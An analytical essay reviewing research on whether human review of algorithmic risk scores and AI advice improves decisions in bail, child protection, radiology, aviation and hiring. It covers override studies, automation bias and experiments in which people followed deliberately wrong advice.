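Green would require an agency to explain in writing why an algorithm is appropriate at all before using one. He would ban some uses, including police facial recognition, however accurate the algorithm became. For other uses, the agency would consider how much individual discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is. It could let a trustworthy algorithm make decisions mostly or entirely alone when they require little discretion, but it should not use an untrustworthy one for decisions that require a lot. In the remaining cases, people would decide by default, and the agency could use the algorithm only as far as rigorous research showed a benefit.

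The agency would also need evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. Green suggests laboratory tests with ordinary volunteers, then with practitioners, followed by monitoring once the tool is in use. The agency would publish its justification, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar process for surveillance technology, which city departments may use only with the council's approval.

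This is a much better test than asking whether a person signs the form, but a laboratory test may come too early. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, reports that tools that give direct answers can make people rely on them more over time and notice fewer errors. He wants agencies to test whether reviewers can still detect failures after repeated exposure. His article also shows that the problem is current, since human review has become a default safeguard in US federal and state proposals.

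Green also requires both that a tool improve people's decisions and that people be able to oversee it, and a tool may meet only one of these conditions. The reviewer who made 30 random overrides raised the errors in 1,000 cases from 50 to about 77. Suppose she would have made 120 errors without the score. The tool has then cut her errors by more than a third, even though she oversees it badly. Under Green's rule, the agency could not use the tool until it found a form of oversight that worked, and until then she would still make 120 errors.

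### Whether a weak safeguard is worse than none

Green himself says that removing human oversight and letting algorithms run alone is "certainly not" the answer. If reviewers catch one wrong score in ten and overturn hardly any right ones, people are slightly better off than with the software alone. A commitment to human oversight therefore doesn't do net harm just because reviewers miss most errors. It would need some further bad effect, such as encouraging agencies to adopt harmful tools.

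A rule requiring human review can increase total harm if it leads more agencies to use a harmful tool, and the less harm reviewers prevent, the less extra adoption this takes. Suppose a share *p* of agencies would use the tool without the rule, and a share *q* would use it with the rule. If review removes a share *c* of the harm, the rule increases total harm when *q*(1 − *c*) is greater than *p*. With *p* at 50%, *q* has to exceed about 56% if review removes 10% of the harm, and about 83% if it removes 40%.

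Green's examples show officials defending their tools by pointing to human oversight, but they don't show how many officials would have dropped those tools without it. If the Wisconsin court could not have relied on judges' discretion, it might have banned COMPAS or found another reason to allow it. Green's argument that oversight rules legitimise bad tools is plausible, but the size of the effect is unknown.

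The rule might also reduce adoption, because reviewers cost money. An agency that wants to automate 100,000 benefit decisions a year would need about 8,300 hours of staff time to review them at five minutes each, or roughly five full-time employees. That could deter an agency that wanted automation only to save money. At 12 seconds per case, however, one clerk could review them all in about two months, so a rule with no minimum standard of review will deter very little adoption.

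A better reply is that human involvement gives people a route of appeal. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, criticises research on oversight for usually focusing on the professional who uses the system. Ji thinks it also matters whether the person subject to the decision can understand and question it. Appeals also make the reviewer's job easier. If 50 of 1,000 decisions are wrong, and 40% of the people with wrong decisions appeal along with 4% of the others, the reviewer gets 58 appeals, of which 20, about a third, are justified. In routine review, only one case in 20 is wrong, and nobody has told the reviewer what to look for.

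But this supports a right to appeal more than it supports sign-off before every decision. A law could allow automated decisions and guarantee a human hearing afterwards. If Wagner is right about nominal reviewers, requiring a signature might weaken the appeal by removing the explanation a person needs to make one. A right to appeal also doesn't help an endangered child whose case the software wrongly screened out, because nobody appeals on the child's behalf.

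In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) questions the idea of oversight as one reviewer working alone with a machine. Drawing on research into how professionals work, Banks argues that expertise, and therefore the quality of oversight, depends on relationships among the professionals who use a system, and on their relationships with its developers and the people it affects. For example, a screener might doubt a score only after talking to her supervisor. Individual overrides would not fix a tool that ignores recent treatment, but if several screeners notice the problem, the developers could correct it for everyone.

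Banks worries that the apparent certainty of a risk score will discourage staff from consulting each other. The essay's figures don't establish this, because they come from a study in which leading chatbots affirmed users' judgements 49% more often than people did, and a score from 1 to 20 contains no flattery. But the general argument matters for Green's proposal. A laboratory test of screeners working alone could underestimate how well they perform in an office where colleagues discuss doubtful cases, and overestimate it in one where nobody has time to talk, so an agency would have to test the tool with its real teams and caseloads.

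## The view that overriding good scores is the larger problem

Some researchers worry more about reviewers who overrule correct scores than about reviewers who approve everything. Someone who trusts the scores more than Green does could take his evidence of bad overrides as a reason to let reviewers override scores less often.

### Formulas and experts

The psychologist Paul Meehl started the debate with a 1954 book comparing clinicians' predictions with statistical ones. Four decades later, Grove and Meehl reviewed 136 studies in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. In their comparison, an expert and a formula each use data about a person, such as test results, life history and interviewers' ratings. The expert thinks the facts over, sometimes with colleagues, while the formula combines them in a fixed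 way. They found that the formula was "almost invariably equal to or superior to" the expert.

In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) found that formulas were on average about 10% more accurate than experts. Depending on the analysis, formulas were substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies and experts in 6% to 16%, so in many studies the two were about equally accurate. The formulas' advantage did not depend on how experienced the experts were. Experts did relatively worse when the data included clinical interviews, which weakens the case for relying on a conversation to correct a bad score. An interview can still turn up a useful fact, but the interviewer may give too much weight to everything else she heard.

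In some experiments, people have matched the algorithm. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated a study in which laypeople predicted reoffending as accurately as an algorithm, and they got nearly the same result. But algorithms were more accurate in three other datasets. The gap was especially large when participants got no immediate feedback, and algorithms also did better when both they and the participants had more risk factors to use. Bail judges work in conditions closer to those in which people did worse, because they seldom learn quickly how a released defendant behaved and their files contain much more than a few facts.

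### Aversion and appreciation

A more accurate formula improves decisions only if people use it. The classic evidence that people resist using algorithms, known as algorithm aversion, comes from experiments Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported in 2015. Participants could tie their pay to an algorithm's forecasts or to a person's. Those who had watched the algorithm make forecasts, and so had seen it err, were less willing to choose it, even if they had also seen it beat the person.

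Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported the opposite tendency in 2019 and called it algorithm appreciation. Their participants moved their estimates further towards advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The preference weakened when participants had to choose between the algorithm and their own judgement. People who made forecasts for a living relied less on the algorithm than laypeople did, and were less accurate as a result.

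Reviewers are in the position where algorithm appreciation was weakest, because they compare the score with their own view and probably consider themselves experts. But they may rarely see a score fail, and seeing failures put Dietvorst's participants off. An agency therefore cannot predict from either experiment what its own reviewers will do. More trust is also not always better, since according to *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters*, algorithms do not necessarily beat people in deeply uncertain settings, and overconfidence in algorithms can make forecasts worse.

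### Judges and bail scores

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on courts, describes the best-known comparison with real decisions, which Kleinberg and colleagues published in 2018. Kleinberg's team trained an algorithm on past bail cases and simulated what would have happened if it had chosen whom to release. In the simulation, the algorithm could reduce either crime (measured mainly as failure to appear in court) by up to 24.7% or the number of people in jail by up to 41.9%.

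The judges had most trouble with high-risk defendants. They released people with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as people with a predicted risk of 48%. They tended to be too lenient with high-risk defendants facing minor charges and too harsh with low-risk defendants facing serious ones. The researchers also trained a model only to imitate the judges, and it did better than the judges did. This suggests that when judges departed from their usual pattern, they were often responding to something irrelevant.

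The algorithm existed only in the simulation, so those judges were not overriding it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies real overrides in a large mid-Atlantic city, covering 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. Each judge received a report with two risk scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest, and a recommendation to release or detain. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain. Since the algorithm recommended detention in only about 16% of cases, there were roughly ten harsh overrides and nine lenient ones in every 100 cases. The overrides therefore changed which people were released, with hardly any effect on the total number.

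A judge who departs from a recommendation may do so because she is more lenient or severe than the algorithm's designers. To separate this preference from skill, Angelova and colleagues compare each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If she released 85% of her defendants, they estimate how many of the 85% with the lowest risk scores would have missed court or been arrested again, and compare that with the number among the defendants she released.

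By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average their overrides raised the rate of misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, about 15% of the mean. An estimated 69% would have done better by choosing at random whom to release.

The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. Judges with better results overrode it about as often as the others and for outwardly similar defendants, so they must have been better at choosing which individuals to override it for. When Angelova and colleagues surveyed the judges, the better ones put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and money, and the weaker ones on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant committed a serious violent offence while on release.

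These judges usually decided from the written report before the hearing, which was by video and generally lasted less than five minutes, so they had little chance to learn anything new. The report did contain facts that the algorithm ignored, such as a description of the charges and any warnings from a pretrial officer. But the study is still weaker evidence about a call screener who can phone a family's caseworker and ask a specific question.

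### The outcomes nobody sees

A judge learns whether a defendant misbehaves on release only if she releases him. Any claim that following the score would have led to better decisions therefore includes a guess about how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and following the score would also mean releasing 80, but not the same 80.

| Group | Defendants | Misconduct if released |
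|---|---|---|
| Judge and score would both release | 70 | 8 |
| Judge releases, score would detain | 10 | 4 |
| Judge detains, score would release | 10 | unknown |
| Judge and score would both detain | 10 | unknown, but irrelevant here |

The judge's decisions lead to 12 cases of misconduct. Following the score would lead to 8, plus one for each of the ten people in the third row who would have misbehaved, so following the score leads to less misconduct if fewer than four of those ten would have.

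The simplest way to fill the gap is to assume that people with the same score carry the same risk. If 10% of released defendants with similar scores misbehave, then one of the ten the judge detained would have done so, and following the score would lead to 9 defendants misbehaving, compared with 12 under the judge's decisions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that a simulation of Virginia's sentencing score relied on this assumption. The assumption fails if the judge detained those ten for a good reason that the data don't record, such as threats to a witness. Then perhaps six of them would have misbehaved, and following the score would lead to 14 defendants misbehaving, compared with the judge's 12.

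Random assignment of cases makes it possible to estimate the missing number. Suppose a more lenient colleague gets a similar set of 100 defendants and releases all 80 with low scores. If nine of them misbehave, the missing number is about one, and if 14 do, it is about six. Few judges are that lenient in every kind of case, so Angelova and colleagues plotted defendants' misconduct rates against release rates for each judge, fitted a line and read off the value at a release rate of 100%. This works only if assignment is as good as random and the line continues in the same direction at release rates higher than those in the data.

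Their main result depends heavily on that method. If they had used only best and worst cases for the detained defendants, without the random assignment, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%. They also tried a more cautious version, which followed the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed best and worst cases for defendants beyond that point, and at least 87% of judges still did worse.

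The claim that most judges did worse than chance is less certain. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 14.7% of all defendants would misbehave if released, while 15.9% of those whom judges did release misbehaved. Judges released 83% of defendants, so these figures imply a rate of only about 9% among the people they detained. Judges may have detained safer people than they released. But the 14.7% estimate has a standard error of one percentage point, which grows to about six points for the 9% figure because the detained group is much smaller. The estimate that 69% of judges did worse than chance has a standard error of 14 points.

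The paper also observes that releasing everybody would lower the misconduct rate. This is true of the rate among released defendants, but the number of incidents would rise from about 13 to about 15 per 100 defendants because more people would be free to commit them.

### Aims the score does not predict

An override that makes predictions worse may still serve a purpose that the score leaves out. Angelova and colleagues chose bail partly because the law in that city required judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, but they also checked whether judges had other priorities. When the researchers weighted offences by their cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm, so concern about serious crime does not explain the judges' poor performance. Concern for racial equality doesn't seem to explain it either. About a third of the judges produced smaller racial gaps than the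 algorithm among defendants who posed the same risk, but the more accurate judges also tended to be fairer.

This defence of the result doesn't apply in sentencing, where judges may also consider punishment and deterrence. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) makes the broader point that accuracy may not be a court's most important goal, and that people may see a human decision as more legitimate. Judges' other aims can be good or bad. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) recounts that judges who departed from risk scores spared young people longer sentences in Virginia but widened racial gaps in Kentucky.

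A reviewer's sound override can also look like a mistake in the outcome data. Allegheny County's original score predicted, among other things, whether someone would report the child again. Suppose a screener learns that a hostile neighbour has made all the reports about a family, and screens out the latest one despite a high score. If the neighbour calls again a month later, her override would be counted as a mistake, although her judgement of the family was more accurate than the score.

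### Scores that are good only on average

The argument so far assumes that the score is good. In the research that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, the tools used at bail hearings have an AUC of 0.64 to 0.73. The AUC is the chance that a tool gives a higher score to a random person who goes on to misbehave than to a random person who doesn't, and a coin toss would get 0.5. At 0.7, the tool ranks about three such pairs in ten wrongly. In a study by Ben-Michael and colleagues, the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used bail score, misclassified more defendants than the judges did. The result of Kleinberg and colleagues therefore may not hold for the tool a particular court uses.

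Even when a score is more accurate than the reviewer on average, some of its errors may be obvious. Suppose a tool is wrong about 200 of 1,000 defendants. In 20 of the files, the criminal record belongs to someone else with the same name, and the tool is wrong in 15 of those. A reviewer who notices the mismatched birth dates and overrides all 20 scores reduces the total to 190 errors. If she also overrides another 100 scores on instinct and is right in 20 of those cases, the total rises to 250. A study of all 120 overrides would correctly find that they did harm overall, but a ban on overrides would also lose the net reduction of ten errors that came from checking the dates. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* likewise suggests keeping an override for errors in the data and unusual facts.

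### Combining a person with a score

Radiology provides a cleaner test, because researchers can show the same images with and without advice and don't have to guess what jailed defendants would have done if released. For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues recruited 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays. Sometimes the radiologists saw only the image, and sometimes they also saw the software's estimated probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. The software was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists.

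Agarwal and colleagues found that showing radiologists the software's estimates did not improve their accuracy on average. The estimates improved accuracy when the software was very confident and reduced it when the software was unsure. Giving radiologists the clinical history, which the software didn't have, did improve their accuracy. The researchers measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five specialists because most of the conditions studied have no definitive test, so higher accuracy here means closer agreement with expert consensus.

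The radiologists made two errors. They gave the software's estimate too little weight, which the paper calls automation neglect. They also treated its estimate as independent of their own, although both came from the same image. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease before anyone looks at the X-ray. A shadow raises the radiologist's estimate to 70%, and the software, using the same shadow, also reports 70%. If she treats the two estimates as separate evidence, she multiplies odds of 7 to 3 by 7 to 3 and gets 49 to 9, or about 84%. She should have stayed near 70%, because both estimates were based on the same shadow.

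In the paper's model, someone whose only mistake is giving the software too little weight is still better off with its advice than without it. The advice can be harmful when the person counts the same information twice. A reviewer who reads a family's long history with child services and then treats a score of 19 as a second reason for alarm may be making this mistake, since the score was largely built from that history.

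*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI help did much better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64, a difference measured in standard deviations), but slightly worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23).

The result depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination did much worse than the AI alone when the AI was the better of the two (−0.54), but it outperformed both when people were better (0.46). In one study that the paper discusses, participants worked with AI systems that were 73% accurate on two tasks. They identified 55% of hotel reviews correctly alone and 69% with help, which was still four points below the AI alone. With photographs of birds, they scored 81% alone and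 90% with help. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to rely on the AI. Explanations and confidence levels, which designers often add to help people judge the advice, made no significant difference.

The average combines experiments with very different results, and the laboratory tasks may not resemble office work. The experiments also measured only the outcomes the researchers chose, usually accuracy. Still, the pattern fits the irony Bainbridge described, that staff are asked to check a tool that outperforms them.

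### What follows for the commitment

If most overrides lower accuracy, a commitment to "no fully autonomous decisions" makes decisions less accurate than they would be if the software decided alone. But the experiments suggest that people decide better with a score than without one, even if they use it badly. Angelova and colleagues estimate that automatic decisions at the judges' own release rates would prevent about 300 offences a year in the city they studied, a benefit worth some $2.8 million. A defender of the commitment could accept the estimate and argue that having a judge who gives reasons and answers for the decision justifies giving up that benefit. That argument is weaker because the judges spent no more than five minutes with each defendant.

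An agency could keep the commitment and instead allow overrides only when the reviewer records a relevant fact that the score lacked. This would prevent some overrides based on hunches, but the weaker bail judges also acted on facts the algorithm did not use. For instance, they gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of misconduct. A list of acceptable facts would work better, provided someone had tested whether each one predicts the outcome. If the list is too short, the reviewer will go back to approving what the software recommends.

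Agencies could also leave overrides to the people who are good at them. Skill seems to last, since judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second. But Angelova and colleagues warn that their estimates for individual judges are generally too imprecise to identify who performs well, even with an average of about 600 cases each. Most agencies would have less data about each reviewer.

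Pressing everyone to defer to the scores does not solve the problem. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, but misconduct rates barely changed. The judges returned to their usual behaviour soon after the vote.

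In Agarwal and colleagues' analysis, the best arrangement sends most patients either to the radiologist alone or to the software alone, and only a few to a radiologist using the software. Rambachan's research on bail, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise, supports a similar division. Automating only the kinds of case in which judges make systematic mistakes improved on human decisions, but the benefit of automating every case depended on what one wanted from the system.

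The commitment forbids this division because the software would decide its share of cases alone. A narrower commitment, requiring a person only for decisions against someone, would permit part of it. A court could automatically release defendants when the algorithm recommended release, so that no judge could override the recommendation and detain them. A judge would still make every decision to detain. Child protection has no similar group of cases that would be easy to automate, because a decision in the parents' favour may leave the child in danger.

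## Experiments on whether people follow wrong advice

Experiments can establish what reviewers would have decided without the score, which studies of court or agency records can rarely do. Researchers give one group wrong advice on cases whose answers are already known, and give another group the same cases without advice. The difference in accuracy between the groups measures the harm that the wrong advice did.

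Many studies use a different comparison. Some compare people who got wrong advice with people who got correct advice. That gap is usually larger than the gap between wrong advice and no advice, because it includes the benefit of good advice as well as the harm of bad advice. Other studies give everyone the same advice but tell half of them that a human expert wrote it. The difference between the two groups shows whether people defer to machines in particular, but not how often they follow bad advice, since they might follow the expert just as readily.

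### Students and pilots in simulated flights

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had 80 students monitor a simulated flight, half with a computer aid and half without. Each student used a joystick to keep an aircraft symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker. The aid announced these events and told students what to press. Out of 100 events, it handled 88 correctly, gave no prompt for six and gave a wrong prompt for six. The researchers had told the students with the aid that it could fail but that the gauges and the map never would.

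According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), students with an automated aid missed about 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Those with the aid also followed about 65% of its wrong prompts, although they could have caught every one by checking the gauges or the map.

Skitka's final report to NASA describes what appears to be the same experiment and also gives the total scores. Students with the aid responded correctly to an average of 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for students without it. Those with the aid gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events it handled properly and about six fewer on the other 12. At those rates, the aid would have stopped helping overall if about 20% of its guidance had been wrong instead of 12%. This calculation treats every mistake as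 equally serious, which would be unrealistic in a real cockpit.

The students underestimated the aid's accuracy. On average they thought it gave correct instructions about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. But those who said it let them offload responsibility for the gauges and the map followed more of the wrong prompts (a correlation of 0.66). These results support the theory that people stop checking to save effort more than the theory that they trust machines too much. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the students answered these questions after the flights, and some might have reported offloading responsibility because they had already stopped watching the gauges.

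Professional pilots also followed wrong advice. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the cockpit display showed a false engine fire warning. The pilots had just been reminded that five other indicators would accompany a real fire, but nearly all shut the engine down. On a questionnaire afterwards, they wrote that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that leaving the engine running would be safer. Those flights had no comparison group. In another team's study that had one, 75% of crews with automatic sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25% of pilots with paper checklists.

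Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots describing their decisions were likely to "remember" cues they had expected but that had not been there. A screener who says she checked the file before agreeing with the score may therefore believe she did and be wrong.

### Radiologists

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting mammogram findings. The radiologists believed that an AI system was suggesting a category for each mammogram, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

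| Radiologists | Correct ratings after a correct suggestion | Correct ratings after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These drops are very large, but nobody rated the mammograms without suggestions, so the drops do not show how much harm the wrong advice did. If inexperienced radiologists would have rated half of the mammograms correctly on their own, correct suggestions raised their accuracy by 30 points and wrong ones lowered it by 30. If they would have rated only a quarter correctly, most of the gap came from the benefit of correct suggestions. A low figure for their unaided accuracy is believable, because Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias, and Mammography Assessment* reports that they gave the system's accuracy a median of nine out of ten and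 their own skill two out of ten.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI in diagnosis, describes a smaller experiment that does compare people's performance with and without advice. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Where the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The missed cancers are omission errors, like the gauge events that the students missed. A screener who looks closely only at flagged cases could similarly miss a child whose family gets a wrongly low score. The test set contained far more AI errors than a clinic would see, and Sánchez treats the result as an early signal.

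In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without an AI system that sometimes marked an aneurysm where there was none. In one scan, for example, it marked a harmless widening where a small artery branches off. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of their readings as unremarkable without the AI, but only 23% when they saw its false alarms. The share fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers. Each percentage comes from 30 readings, so one or two unusual readers could have changed it a good deal.

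### Doctors and a chatbot

Unlike a number or a coloured mark, a language model's advice can include a whole argument for a wrong conclusion. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations if they wished. Half got the unmodified recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

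Graders who didn't know which group a doctor was in scored the reasoning. Doctors averaged 84.9% with sound recommendations and 73.3% with flawed ones, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If those averages cover all six cases, and the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, scores in those three fell by about 28 points. Using ChatGPT was voluntary, and about 70% of participants in both groups consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

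The doctors were still susceptible to flawed ChatGPT recommendations after taking the course. Every participant had taken it, so the trial cannot show whether it made them less susceptible. The trial also had no group working without ChatGPT, so it cannot show whether the flawed recommendations left doctors worse off than having no recommendations.

Sánchez also reviews a trial of fifty doctors in which access to GPT-4 made little difference. Doctors with access scored 76% and doctors with only conventional resources scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored a median of 92% on the trial's cases. So doctors given a chatbot can follow it when it is wrong and also fail to benefit when it is right. This trial did not measure why the doctors failed to benefit, but its investigators suggest, among other things, that they wrote poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first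 impression.

### Pathologists and partial influence

A reviewer can also move her estimate towards a suggested number without fully accepting or rejecting it. Psychologists call this anchoring, the tendency for an early piece of information to have too much influence on a later estimate. Rosbach and colleagues measured it separately from automation bias in their experiment on tumour-cell percentages.

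In the 38 cases they counted as automation bias, the AI's error had moved an expert from the correct side of a 25% mark, a threshold that matters for a genetic test, to the wrong side. For anchoring, the researchers used all the estimates and fitted a statistical model of the form

final estimate = (1 − *w*) × own estimate + *w* × AI estimate,

where *w* is the weight on the AI. The fitted weights were about 0.44 for the AI and 0.55 for the expert's own earlier estimate.

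Suppose an expert's first estimate is 20%, the AI's is 40% and the truth is 18%. If she gives the AI's estimate a weight of 0.44, she ends at about 29%, and the case counts as automation bias because she has crossed the 25% mark. If her first estimate is instead 40%, the AI's is 80% and the truth is 45%, she ends at about 58%. Her error has grown from 5 points to almost 13, but the case does not count because she started above 25%. Similarly, a wrong risk score of 19 could make a screener more worried about a family without changing whether she sent investigators.

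A weight near one half can be reasonable. Rosbach and colleagues cite the view that someone given independent, well-meant advice should generally move about halfway towards it, while people usually move about 30% of the way. But the pathologists also moved towards the AI when it was inaccurate, though less far. The AI's errors were realistic, since the researchers did not plant any, and its detections were highly accurate on only about half the images.

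Both measures are weakened by the lack of a control group that estimated twice without the AI. Visual estimates vary a lot, so some experts would have crossed the 25% mark on a second look anyway. Their second estimates would also have correlated with the AI's to some extent, because both depend on the same image. Both figures therefore probably overstate the AI's influence somewhat.

### Scores and recommendations about people

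In experiments with medical images, someone can usually establish the right answer, which is an advantage. Experiments closer to decisions in courts, hiring and welfare involve predictions, and reviewers who hold opinions about the groups concerned.

In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen reported experiments in which crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk used a risk score to help them make predictions about criminal defendants awaiting trial and about loan applicants. The researchers varied how participants saw and used the score. They planted no errors, so any mistakes in the scores were the model's own. Some arrangements improved the predictions, but under all of them participants could not judge the score's accuracy or their own, and they did not rely on the score more when it performed better. Relying on scores the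 right amount on average is of little use if a reviewer can't tell which scores are accurate.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands for *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). The first two had 605 and 904 participants, and the third had 1,345 civil servants. Participants received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other information that gave them reason to doubt it. They did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in any of the experiments, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc conclude that they found no automation bias.

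This finding is narrow, because a test of this kind finds no automation bias if people follow a bad prediction equally often whoever made it, even though the prediction still causes harm. In a medical experiment that Sánchez describes, doctors received the same incorrect advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert, and it reduced their accuracy to a similar extent in both cases. For an agency deciding whether human review will catch a bad score, the useful comparison is between decisions made with the score and decisions made without one.

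The second Dutch experiment also tested for selective adherence. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction that matched a stereotype about the person's group, again with no significant difference between the algorithm and the expert. Selective adherence can make a tool's errors harm one group more than another even if the tool treats both alike. Suppose it wrongly labels 100 people in each of two groups as high risk, and reviewers correct 40 of those errors in one group and 20 in the other. That leaves 60 people wrongly labeled in the first group and 80 in the second.

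The civil servants in the third experiment did not show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the civil servants were more alert because of a recent scandal in which Dutch authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results to check childcare benefits. That is plausible, but civil servants may also differ from other people in ways unrelated to the scandal, and one experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

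In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington tested whether people follow racially biased hiring recommendations from a simulated AI. They had 528 people screen résumés for 16 occupations, and controlled the quality of the résumés to isolate the effect of race. Participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates when they had no AI recommendations or when the recommendations favoured no group. When the AI favoured one group, participants favoured that group too, in up to 90% of cases.

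Participants in that study had little to correct in any single decision. If two candidates are equally good, choosing the recommended one is defensible, so most of the individual choices would not count as over-reliance. Together they would still amount to discrimination, which becomes visible only across many decisions. Requiring a human decision is poorly suited to preventing this kind of harm, because the person reviews one case at a time.

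*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports a similar test in which 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions. Some got advice from an AI that discriminated and others from one programmed to be fair, and they were equally likely to follow either. Decisions made with the fair system showed less gender bias, which suggests that the choice of system did more to limit discrimination than human oversight did. Even with the fair system, the professionals' own biases still affected their decisions.

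### Why the results differ

Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, found conflicting results on whether automation bias occurs at all, even among studies in which the software had the same role, recommending an answer for a person to accept or reject. Part of the conflict comes from the comparisons described above. The rest seems to depend on the reviewer, the case and what checking the recommendation would involve.

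Experience in the task usually helps, but how much it helps varies widely. Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than inexperienced ones in both imaging studies that compared them, and more experienced pathologists relied on the AI less. Expert radiologists ignored the false aneurysms completely but rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly after a wrong suggestion. The engine-fire message misled nearly all the professional pilots.

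In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied how knowledge of AI, as distinct from knowledge of the task, affects reliance on its advice. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft in a national security scenario, some with a human or AI decision aid. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most inclined to over-rely on it, and over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. The difficulty of the task and the description of the aid as highly competent also affected the results. If the pattern holds in offices, a short introduction to AI could lead staff who had trusted it too little to over-rely on it.

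People depend more on advice when cases are difficult. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, cites a pathology study in which an AI assistant improved performance overall but led readers to follow wrong suggestions on hard cases. It also cites a chest X-ray experiment in which clinicians, including experts, followed incorrect advice even after the researchers had told them the system was unreliable. Such a general warning doesn't identify which advice is wrong.

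The last difference is whether people had contrary evidence available. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more as an answer becomes harder to verify independently. But students in the flight simulator obeyed most of the wrong prompts even though the gauges they needed to check were on the same screen. They were busy steering, and more time would have helped them. An inexperienced radiologist can see the whole mammogram and has no competing task, but she may not recognise what contradicts the suggestion without more training in mammography. By the standard that Jovchevski and colleagues propose, her mistake could still count as automation bias if a competent radiologist would have seen the contradiction.

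Checking most risk scores takes time and may not show whether they are wrong. A screener can look up a family's recent treatment, but she has other calls waiting. Learning that the mother is recovering also wouldn't settle whether a score of 19 is wrong, whereas a gauge in the red zone is conclusive.

### Whether the results carry over to real reviewers

These experiments may mostly catch people who have no reason to check the advice. Green and Chen's participants were crowd workers who earned a small sum for finishing the task, and copying the score had no effect on a real defendant. The flight-simulator students took part for course credit. A judge, however, has training and a reputation to protect, and her decisions affect real defendants. Ziadeh and Knoche make a related criticism of research on AI assistance. They say that studies too often use tasks without a realistic context and do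 too little testing with the people who would use the system.

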